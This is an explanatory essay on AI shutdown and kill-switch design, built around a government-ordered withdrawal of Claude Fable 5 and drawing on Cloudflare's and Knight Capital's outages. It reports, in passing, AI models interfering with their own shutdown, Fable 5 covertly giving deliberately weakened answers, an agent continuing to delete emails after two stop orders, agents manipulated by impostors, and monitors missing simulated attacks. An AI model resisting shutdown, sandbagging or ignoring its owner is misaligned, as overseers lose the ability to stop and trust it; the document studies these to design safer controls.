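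Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

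Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. The company was testing its own product, but the report names the models, so others can repeat the test. The government's side comes mostly from unnamed officials. According to *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, one official said the administration had earlier pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. The same official wanted the models restricted until the government's national security apparatus was better protected, which could take several weeks.

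Anthropic withdrew Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Its status page notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, went up at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown, which collects such notices. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute to find out when it would stop responding. At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to the models, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026).

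| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | The directive arrives |
| 6:51 p.m. | A 90-minute deadline would run out, if it started on receipt |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts its status notice |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the chat app and in Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon notifies its cloud customers |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's script gets its first error |
| 10:03 p.m. | Anthropic's status history lists elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8, the suggested substitute |

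Willison's script thus lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Other customers may have lost access earlier, and the 90 minutes may have been counted from a later moment. Either way, the company needed most of an evening, even though it wanted to comply and either controlled every server involved or had a contract with whoever did.

In Anthropic's own apps, open Fable 5 sessions reportedly ended in an error and new ones ran on another model. Customers' programs got a 404 error with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8", followed by a link to the statement. This was a good error for something put together in a few hours, because most client software won't retry it and a developer who reads it learns what to do next. Code 451 would have been more exact, because a program could then have told a legal order from a typing mistake without parsing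 the message.

### What customers lost

The companies that resell Anthropic's models passed on the news at very different speeds. Netlify, which hosts websites and offers AI models through a gateway, told its customers at 4:25 a.m. Eastern that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) also shows that Netlify marked the incident resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before the model returned. Vercel was more candid in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, telling users that it didn't know "if or when" access would return.

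The errors on Opus 4.8 began four minutes after Willison's access ended. A rush of customers moving to the substitute would explain them, but the timing is suggestive at best, because the status history lists no cause and Opus 4.8 had also had two periods of errors on June 8.

Subscribers lost money as well as access. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reports, second-hand, that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14, provided they canceled by June 20. For businesses, the longer-lasting effect may be on purchasing. Harvey's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (2026) points to buyers who now worried that a model could disappear overnight because of politics. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed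 to check the nationality of their own AI users.

None of these accounts includes a count of failed jobs or an estimate of losses. The models had been out for only three days, so few companies can have built much on them. The same order against a model that customers had used for a year would probably have done far more damage.

### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1. The big cloud platforms were to follow as quickly as possible. Until July 7, subscribers on most plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, after which they needed usage credits.

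Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A customer's program could therefore send the same request on July 1 as on June 12 and get an answer from a different model. A notice that service has returned needs to include changes like this, or customers will assume that they can resume work as before.

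Earlier halts also affect how people interpret later faults. On July 17, a billing error stopped users from selecting Fable 5 for up to about an hour. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) shows that Anthropic first announced only that it was investigating, then described the problem four minutes later. During those four minutes, a customer who remembered the June halt could reasonably have wondered whether the government had intervened again.

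### What a graceful withdrawal would have needed

Anthropic could have kept service running for its American users only if it had known each user's nationality before the letter came. That was more realistic for Mythos 5, which had a short list of vetted partners, and this probably helps explain why Mythos 5 came back first, to selected American organizations. Even so, an American company may have foreign employees. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Checking all their passports would be slow and intrusive and would create a database that thieves would target, so many customers might prefer an occasional outage.

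Splitting requests by task wouldn't have satisfied the order either. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every computer security request to an older model within hours, but the directive restricted access to the models for any use.

Advance notice would have made the shutdown less disruptive. Anthropic normally gives customers weeks of notice before it retires a feature. For example, its *Claude Platform release notes* announced on October 30, 2026, that a fast mode for Opus 4.8 would end on November 30, that requests for it would then return an error, and that customers could move to Opus 5.5. In June, the public had 69 minutes between the status notice and the first error in Willison's log, late on a Friday evening in New York and in the middle of the night in London. If the official's account is right, Anthropic knew before the launch that the government objected, and it could have drafted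 a withdrawal plan and given its resellers a contact. However, it had no particular reason to expect an order this broad.

Customers could have done part of the work themselves. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) argues that organizations need a plan for any shutdown, now that several bills in Congress would make shutdowns more likely. At a minimum, the plan should name a substitute for each use of a model, and the organization should have already tested that substitute on real work at normal volume. A substitute that handles ten test requests may still fail when every other customer switches to it at once.

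### When another model takes over

Customers do not always want a fallback to keep work going. If a different model takes over a task and nobody is told, people may miss its mistakes because they don't know to look for them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in its first days, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to users who asked for help with advanced AI development, without telling them. The model's safety documentation disclosed the practice, which Anthropic estimated affected 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologized and made the limits visible. The effect on users was the same as an unannounced fallback to a weaker model, though strictly speaking the model hadn't changed. They had no reason to check the answers more carefully or take their questions elsewhere.

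In a chat, a visible notice mostly solves the problem. Switching models is harder with agents because the substitute takes over a half-finished job. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning to the customer, so the customer can't pass it to the substitute, and any plan that appears only in that reasoning may be lost. Fable 5 also accepts up to a million tokens at once, so a long task's history may not fit in a substitute that accepts fewer. An automatic switch transfers permissions too, so if a company tested one model for months before letting it issue refunds, a model that nobody has tested for that job can now issue them.

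Anthropic lets developers retry a refused request on another Claude model through Anthropic's servers, their client library, or their own code. Anthropic describes these methods for refusals, so developers should test whether they also work for a withdrawn model, which produces an error instead. If the halt covers every Claude model, none of these methods helps, and developers need a second provider or a manual procedure.

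Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists a change that is more useful for agents. A developer can now have a script run before any change of model, and the script can block the switch, ask for confirmation or attach a note. A cautious rule would let the substitute model answer questions immediately but make it start action-taking tasks afresh from the tool log, after a person has approved. On June 12, this rule would have annoyed anyone who only wanted a bug fixed, but the wait seems well worth it when an agent is halfway through switching a company's servers to a new database layout.

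Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization* describes a simpler control that lets an administrator choose in advance which model each group of employees starts with. This setting is a good place to record the tested substitute, as long as the substitute isn't itself under suspicion.

### Notice versus secrecy

Warning people before a halt protects those who depend on the system, such as a hospital and its patients, but it may also alert whoever is causing the trouble. A criminal who is misusing a model can copy what they need and leave, and an agent with access to the company's email can read the announcement of its own shutdown. Notifying everyone also takes time, during which the harm continues.

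The June withdrawal was an unintended example of this tension. At 9:01 p.m., 58 minutes before the cutoff, Willison could quote Anthropic's statement and still use Fable 5, so anyone who knew the bypass had about an hour's public notice to exploit it. That delay was a real gap if the danger was as serious as the government believed, but it hardly mattered if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things.

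Most of the conflict disappears if the company prepares the notice beforehand and sends it at the moment of the cut:

1. Well before any emergency, staff write a message for each kind of halt, with blanks for the time and the models affected. Lawyers approve the wording, and somebody keeps the contact list current.
2. The company stores the messages and the accounts that send them where its AI systems can neither read nor change them.
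3. The command that cuts off the system also switches the gateway to the prepared error and sends the messages.
4. A person follows up with whatever the company has learned, and with the time of the next update.

The shutdown message can leave out the reason. The government's letter gave Anthropic no details of its security concern, but Anthropic could still tell customers which models had stopped and what to use instead. Investigators can withhold the cause for days while client programs still receive instructions on whether to retry.

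If everyone is notified at the same time, the hospital still has no time to find its nurses. It needs either a private warning beforehand or a fallback that takes over as soon as the error arrives, such as a simple program that marks every message urgent until someone reads it. A provider could phone a short list of critical customers a few minutes ahead, but one of them might leak the news or be the source of the problem. The call is unnecessary if the customer has a good automatic fallback.

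Resellers are an easier case. Anthropic had already made the suspension public, so there was nothing left to keep secret, but Netlify's customers didn't get their notice until about seven and a half hours later. Netlify could have notified them before midnight with a gateway rule that posted a prepared notice after the first few hundred identical 404s.

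## Whether the switch will work

A kill switch can fail like any other safeguard. It may do nothing when someone needs it, or it may stop a healthy system because of a fault, a mistake or a forged command. It may also stop the right system but break something else.

### Two switches that fail together

In process-safety engineering, a safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to act when needed.

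Suppose the company with the records agent can stop it in two ways, by killing the agent program or by revoking its database credential, and each method fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, the probabilities multiply:

**0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001**

Both methods then fail together once in 10,000 demands.

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at the same time. Engineers often express its size as the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If the beta factor is 10 percent, each method's 0.01 consists of 0.001 from the shared cause and 0.009 of its own. The pair fails if the shared cause strikes or if both methods happen to fail separately:

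**0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108**

That is about once in 925 demands, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten of those failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both methods fail together once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 |
| 5% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 925 |
| 20% | 480 |

A third method with the same weakness would improve the figure only from 925 to about 1,000. Halving the common-cause share to 5 percent would nearly double the figure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, also distinguishes redundancy from independence and suggests building safeguards with different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

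The best field data come from oil and gas. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. It recommends a beta factor (the share of a component's failures that also affect its backups) of 12 percent for shutdown valves, where an industry handbook had used 5 percent, and 11 to 20 percent for the other equipment. A designer who trusted the handbook would have expected a pair of valves to be about twice as reliable as it was. The percentages don't carry over to a software kill switch, because they varied widely between installations and valves corrode in ways that software doesn't, but underestimating shared failures would make redundant kill switches look more reliable than they are in the same way.

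### What software switches have in common

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of university slides, separates the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. Looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. Software switches commonly share these parts:

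| Shared part | How both switches can fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Operators sign in to both through one service, and it is down | Keep an emergency account that doesn't use that service |
| Network | Both commands travel over a network that is overloaded or already cut | Give one switch its own connection |
| Configuration system | Both switches are settings that the same system distributes, and it has jammed | Have one switch act directly, for example on the power supply |
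| Cloud region | Both control tools run in one group of data centers, and it has lost power | Run one tool somewhere else |

If all of an agent's shutdown controls are in one cloud region, an outage there is dangerous when the agent also runs in other regions, because it can keep running after operators lose access to the controls. If the agent runs only in that region, the outage stops it too.

Manual switches also share the person on call. If that person misses one alert in 50, no combination of manual switches can do better than one failure in 50. Perez reports that a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped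 another person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The faster response is encouraging, though a single comparison proves little.

Training and a clear rule aren't always enough. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to figures Perez cites, they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default, but an hour could pass before the pause even if everyone follows the procedure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

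Adding a second AI monitor may help less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in their failures. The paper also cites research that found models' errors become more alike as they become more capable.

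Running the same monitor again is an even weaker safeguard, because it can miss the same attacks each time. Axios reports that Anthropic tested a monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks, as part of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor missed 20 attacks all ten times and caught 8 every time, so it caught between 23 and 47 percent of attacks in an average trial. If every trial had been independent, at most about three of the 40 attacks would be expected to escape all ten.

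The system being stopped can also be a common cause of failure. Perez cites tests in which some AI models interfered with their own shutdown. A kill switch must therefore work without the cooperation of the system it stops. That system should have no permission to change the switch, the login operators use for it, or the log they check afterward.

### Cloudflare's kill switch, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites and delivers their pages. On December 5, 2025, its engineers used a kill switch to turn off a minor internal tool and caused an outage. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day:

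1. Engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They raised the amount of each request that Cloudflare's firewall can hold for inspection, and rolled the change out gradually.
2. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on it, so the engineers decided to turn it off.
3. They used the firewall's kill switch, which exists to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. Its orders travel through a configuration system that reaches the whole network within seconds.
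4. The rule they disabled was of a type called "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The software correctly skipped it.
5. Later code still looked for the results of the skipped rules. It found nothing, raised an error, and the server answered the visitor's request with code 500, an internal failure.

The failures began at 08:47 UTC and reached their full extent a minute later. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50, reversed the change at 09:11 and restored all traffic at 09:12. The outage affected only sites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of firewall rules. The affected customers accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic.

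The engineers had followed a written procedure, and the kill switch had worked several times before. But nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule, so those earlier uses had not run the faulty code, which had contained the bug for years. Candea and Fox's complaint about seldom-run recovery code applies equally to kill switches, whose past successes are evidence only for the kinds of target they were used on.

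Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The same configuration system spread the fault and delivered the repair. If the fault had disabled that system, the damage could have been worse, because the engineers would have needed another way to deliver the repair.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that the company now releases most configuration changes in stages, with automatic checks that can reverse them. A staged rollout would have been better on December 5, when the change wasn't urgent. In an emergency, however, it leaves the harmful system running on every server the shutdown order hasn't reached. A company therefore still needs a fast way to send emergency orders, and it should test that method beforehand on every kind of target.

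### False activation

An unnecessary halt can do as much harm as a necessary one, because it interrupts the same work and cuts off the same users, such as hospitals. Someone may order an unnecessary halt to cause that harm.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to manipulate AI agents on the messaging platform Discord, and one agent shut down for an impostor. A researcher changed their display name to match the agent owner's. In a channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There it relied on the name and tone, and followed orders to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

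In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a rulebook that the researcher could edit later. After one edit, the agent tried to shut down other agents.

Single demonstrations like these can't show how often agents would be fooled. Still, typed orders have proved unreliable. The Discord agent obeyed a stranger, and OpenClaw kept deleting its owner Summer Yue's emails after she had twice ordered it to stop.

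The remedy is authentication, which means checking that the person giving the order is who they claim to be. *Agents of Chaos* suggests giving the agent its owner's permanent Discord ID, but notes that this is only a partial fix and works only on Discord. A more reliable method is to take the decision away from the model. The operator sends the stop order to a separate control program, which accepts it only with proof such as a physical security key. Providing the proof may take half a minute, or much longer if the operator doesn't have the key with them.

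Requiring a second person to approve gives more protection against false activation but makes it more likely that a necessary stop won't happen. Suppose each approver, independently of the others, wrongly refuses one necessary stop in 100 and wrongly approves one unnecessary stop in 100:

| Approval needed | A necessary stop fails once in | An unnecessary stop goes ahead once in |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 100 |
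| Either of two people | 10,000 | 50 |
| Both of two people | 50 | 10,000 |
| Any two of three people | 3,400 | 3,400 |

Requiring two out of three approvals looks like the best of these options, but the figures are valid only if the approvers fail independently. One convincing forgery can fool all three, and one failed phone network can make all three unreachable. Waiting for a second approval also delays the shutdown. If it takes five minutes, an agent that makes one tool call a second will make 300 more calls in that time.

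Requiring two people to approve a halt also conflicts with the rule for machinery that a single human action must be enough to stop it. A sensible compromise is to let one authenticated person stop or isolate a single agent, but require two for a halt that would cut off thousands of customers or for any irreversible action, such as deleting a model's weights.

Equipment that can injure people nearby needs a stop button that works without a login. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. But people can press such a button as a prank, and Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons for that reason. It put up signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London discourages misuse with fines. These work well enough for a button on a wall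 but do little to deter an anonymous attacker online.

Designers can also choose which way a switch tends to fail. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid license. If the authorities withheld the license, the chips would stop without anyone having to reach them. But a fault in the licensing system could stop healthy chips, so the design makes failures on demand less likely and false activations more likely.

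### Drills

A broken kill switch looks the same as a working one until someone uses it. Hauge and colleagues note that a functional test or a real emergency typically reveals the dangerous faults that automatic checks miss.

How often to test depends on how often faults arise. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teach simplified formulas for the average probability of failure on demand. In the simplest case, a hidden fault appears at rate λ, and the operator tests the switch at intervals of τ and repairs any fault at once. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for half an interval, so the probability is roughly:

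**λτ/2**

If something breaks the switch once every five years on average and the company tests it once a year, there is about a 10 percent chance that the switch won't work when it is needed. Testing every three months reduces that chance to 2.5 percent. To reach the one failure in 100 demands assumed earlier, the company would have to test about every five weeks. Software mostly breaks when somebody changes it, so the company should also test after any change to the login, the network or the agent's permissions.

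Proving that a switch is reliable takes many successful tests. As a rule of thumb, if a switch passes n tests without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 demands therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure. Halting a whole service 300 times is impractical, but a program can stop a test session every night and reach 300 tests in ten months. A yearly live drill of the larger switches would cover what the nightly test can't, especially how people respond.

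A drill needs measurements, or the staff may learn only that they got through it:

| Measure | How to take it | What a bad result might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the alert to the order | Staff spend 20 minutes looking for someone with the authority to stop the agent |
| Time to full stop | From the order to the last change in the outside systems' own logs | The console shows "stopped" after 12 seconds, but the database records another change four minutes later |
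| Work lost | Compare the agent's journal with the outside systems | Thirty tasks have no known outcome |
| Dependents missed | Look for failing calls from anyone who got no notice | The billing software fails, and its owner wasn't on the list |

The Cloudflare outage is a good reason to test a shutdown first on a copy of the system, then on one live server, and only then on the whole system. Some drills should disable the normal login or happen at night. Others should include a forged stop order to find out whether anyone obeys it.

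Cloudflare has published more about its drills than most companies. It protects its own infrastructure with its own products, so a network outage could also lock its engineers out of the tools they need to repair it. Only a handful of people had emergency access. The company built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services and rehearsed them in small teams. It then held an engineering-wide drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. A separate team practiced writing updates for customers. Cloudflare doesn't report how long anything took.

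AI companies have published less. For its 2026 report card, the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed companies about which parts of an emergency response they had in place. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only one to report a full live drill in the previous 12 months. OpenAI described its incident plans, on-call staff and ability to roll back a model worldwide, which it had used in 2025 to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic referred to its published policies. The index shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

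Z.ai ticked a box but did not describe the drill or its results, and its overall grade in the index was D-minus. A year earlier, when it was called Zhipu AI, it had not ticked that box, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). Neither had OpenAI or xAI, the only other companies that answered.

The survey's 12-hour standard for a rapid rollback is also lenient. OpenAI's agents took about that long to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

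The public has so far gotten better measurements from real emergencies, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the halting of the ExploitGym runs, than from drills.

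## Choosing how long to wait

Drills can measure how quickly a switch acts, but someone still has to decide how long the system may keep running after the shutdown order. That depends mainly on how fast the system is doing harm and how much would be lost by cutting its work short. A small model makes this trade-off explicit.

### A model of the grace period

Suppose an alarm has gone off and an operator is about to order a halt. Let:

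- **p** be the chance that the alarm is real
- **h** be the harm per second, in dollars, while the system runs, if the alarm is real
- **N** be the number of tasks in flight
- **c** be the cost of cutting one task off
- **m** be the mean time the tasks still need

A grace period of T seconds adds an expected harm of p·h·T. When it ends, a share e^(−T/m) of the tasks is still unfinished, as with draining, and cutting those off costs N·c·e^(−T/m). The expected loss is the sum:

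**L(T) = p·h·T + N·c·e^(−T/m)**

Each further second of waiting adds p·h to the first term and takes (N·c/m)·e^(−T/m) off the second. The saving shrinks as tasks finish, so the operator should wait until the two are equal and then stop. Solving for T gives the best grace period:

**T\* = m·ln(N·c / (p·h·m))**

The quantity p·h·m is the expected harm during the time an average task still needs to finish. If it is at least N·c, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the operator should halt the system immediately.

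Suppose 50 tasks are in flight, each costs $10 to cut off and needs another 20 seconds on average, and the alarm has a 50% chance of being real. N·c is $500. If the system does $10 of harm a second, p·h·m is $100 and the best wait is 20·ln 5, or about 32 seconds. At $1,000 a second, p·h·m is $10,000, far more than $500, so the best wait is zero. The table compares these waits with the defaults of 30 seconds in Kubernetes and 90 in systemd.

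| Harm per second | Best wait | Expected loss at the best wait | Immediate halt | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 78 s | $49 | $500 | $127 | $51 |
| $10 | 32 s | $261 | $500 | $262 | $456 |
| $50 | 0 | $500 | $500 | $862 | $2,256 |
| $1,000 | 0 | $500 | $500 | $15,112 | $45,006 |

The exact wait matters little when the harm is slow. Doubling p, h or the cost of a task changes the best wait by only 14 seconds. However, halting too early in this model can cost at most the $500 of work in progress, while the cost of waiting too long has no limit.

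Waiting is harder to justify when tasks are long. With the same $500 at stake and tasks that need another 30 minutes on average, an immediate halt is better once the harm exceeds about 56 cents a second, compared with $50 a second for the 20-second tasks. Operators of long-running agents should therefore seldom wait for whole tasks to end, although waiting for the current step may still be worthwhile.

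### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes a steady rate of harm, but an agent that is breaking into one machine after another does more harm each minute. If the rate grows as h·e^(gT), the best wait becomes ln(N·c/(p·h·m)) divided by (g + 1/m). In the $10 example, a rate that doubles every 20 seconds shortens the best wait from 32 seconds to 19. Growth doesn't change the point at which an immediate halt becomes best, because that point depends on the rate of harm when the operator gives the order.

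Harm can also happen all at once. If an agent has one chance in 1,000 each second of deleting a database worth $1 million, h is $1,000 and the operator should halt it at once. Halting it after the deletion achieves nothing. Perez makes a similar point about physical harm, where a stop that comes seconds late may not prevent any of it. Even an immediate halt may be too slow for such actions, so the agent program should require approval before taking them. The model also can't be used to put a dollar value on a death. A cautious operator would treat a threat to life as a reason for an immediate halt unless stopping also endangers someone.

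Some tasks may cost far more to interrupt than others. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's servers to a new database layout might lead to $5,000 in repairs, while stopping each of the other 49 tasks costs $10. Basing the wait on the average cost would give all 50 tasks about 80 seconds to protect one of them.

Deciding task by task is better, if the operator can do it. Suppose each task does its own harm, which ends when the task does. Letting it finish causes an expected loss of p·h·m, where h is now the harm from that one task, and cutting it off causes a loss of c. If durations are exponential, the expected remaining time is the same however long the task has run, so this comparison never changes. The operator should therefore either cut the task off at once or let it finish.

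If the 50 tasks in the original example share the $10 a second equally, each does 20 cents of harm a second. Letting one finish costs $2 in expected harm and cutting it off costs $10, so the operator should let them all finish. The total expected loss is $100, compared with $261 for the best single deadline. A task that does $5 of harm a second would cost $50 to finish, so the operator should cut it off. Choosing task by task works only if somebody knows which tasks are harmful. A deadline is still useful as a backstop, because real tasks sometimes hang.

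Some work is worth nothing until it is complete. The training job described earlier needs a minute to save its state, which preserves about $8,000 worth of computing on average and uses about $800 worth. Killing it after 30 seconds loses the work despite the risk taken and computing used while waiting. The operator should therefore allow either the full minute or no time at all. Waiting is worthwhile unless the expected harm, p·h, exceeds about $120 a second.

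The model also leaves out injuries caused by the stop itself. Suppose a machine does $1,000 of harm a second, as in the last row of the table, but its controlled shutdown takes a minute. The expected loss from the controlled shutdown is about $30,000, so it is better only if an abrupt stop would do at least $29,500 of additional damage, which it easily could in a chemical plant. Builders still should not assume that a controlled shutdown is harmless, since a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

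Nobody can estimate all these quantities during an emergency, so the builders have to make rough estimates beforehand and give the operator a default for each kind of system. An incident on a stock exchange in 2012 showed how much a missing default can cost.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker responsible for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed stocks. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the company. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

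Knight had an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the function.

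When trading opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

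That is an average of about $170,000 for each second the router ran. At that rate, if tasks needed another 20 seconds to finish, even a 1% chance that the alarm was real would justify an immediate halt, unless interrupting them cost more than $34,000. The chance was much higher than 1% by the time senior staff saw huge positions building up at the opening.

Nobody at Knight gave the order to stop, so the length of a grace period made no difference. The technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This spread the fault, because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

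Knight had missed earlier warnings. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted stock piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no similar control.

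According to the SEC, Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If Knight lost money at a steady rate, a rule to disconnect after five minutes without a diagnosis would have avoided about $410 million of the loss. It would have saved more if the failed repair sped up the losses. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule for brokers.

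### What a trading kill switch leaves open

Disconnecting the router would have stopped Knight's losses from growing, but Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Today's rules on trading kill switches have the same limit. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the British version of an EU regulation, requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling those orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm's positions stay open and their value keeps changing with the market.

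The regulation requires a firm to have separate arrangements for managing its positions, and to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Treating positions separately is sensible because canceling an order is quick and usually reduces risk, while selling positions in a hurry can increase the loss.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains the cancellation duty. A firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision, but it doesn't need a single button connected to all its systems. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) goes into more detail about the procedure. It expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, to write down what will happen to outstanding orders, and to test how fast the switches work. It also expects them to plan for failures in which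 trading stops and failures in which it continues out of control.

An exchange can block or cancel a firm's orders from outside the firm. CME Group is a large American exchange operator, and its *Kill Switch* describes a tool that blocks new orders in less than a second. Canceling existing orders can take longer, and the tool doesn't cancel resting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. An operator who uses it overnight therefore has to check again before the market opens. Brokers can choose how much to stop, from a single trading connection to everything that passes through a clearing firm, according to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*.

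*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, describes a more selective kill switch. It may block orders that would increase a firm's risk and still allow those that reduce it, so a firm that has bought too much could sell but not buy. FIA also wants the automatic cancellation of orders when a connection drops to be optional, because cancellation can increase risk, for example if the canceled order was protecting the firm against a fall in prices.

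Other rules are meant to stop a fault like Knight's before anyone needs the kill switch. Under the British regulation, a trading system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks firms to check the running total of the small orders against the large order they came from, in case the algorithm gets into a loop. That check would probably have caught Power Peg. The briefing also advises firms that use another company's algorithm to keep the power to suspend it without that company's consent, which would be a good condition for anyone renting an AI agent.

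### The case for immediate halts by default

Knight's staff kept a harmful system running while they looked for the cause. One response is to make an immediate halt the default for AI systems and require a reason for anything slower. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems can do harm faster than people can respond.
2. People often can't find out in time whether an alarm is real or what caused it.
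3. People can usually recover the work that an immediate halt destroys, but they often can't undo the harm.

An operator in doubt should therefore stop the system at once and investigate afterward.

Plenty of AI harm is slow, which counts against the first premise. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong tax advice may do its damage over months, so another 30 seconds hardly matters. Even agents may give some warning. Perez cites a study in which agents drifted toward violations through small, sensible-looking steps, and a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps ahead. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* analyzed, three to four steps of average length would take about a minute and a half, though typical steps were much shorter.

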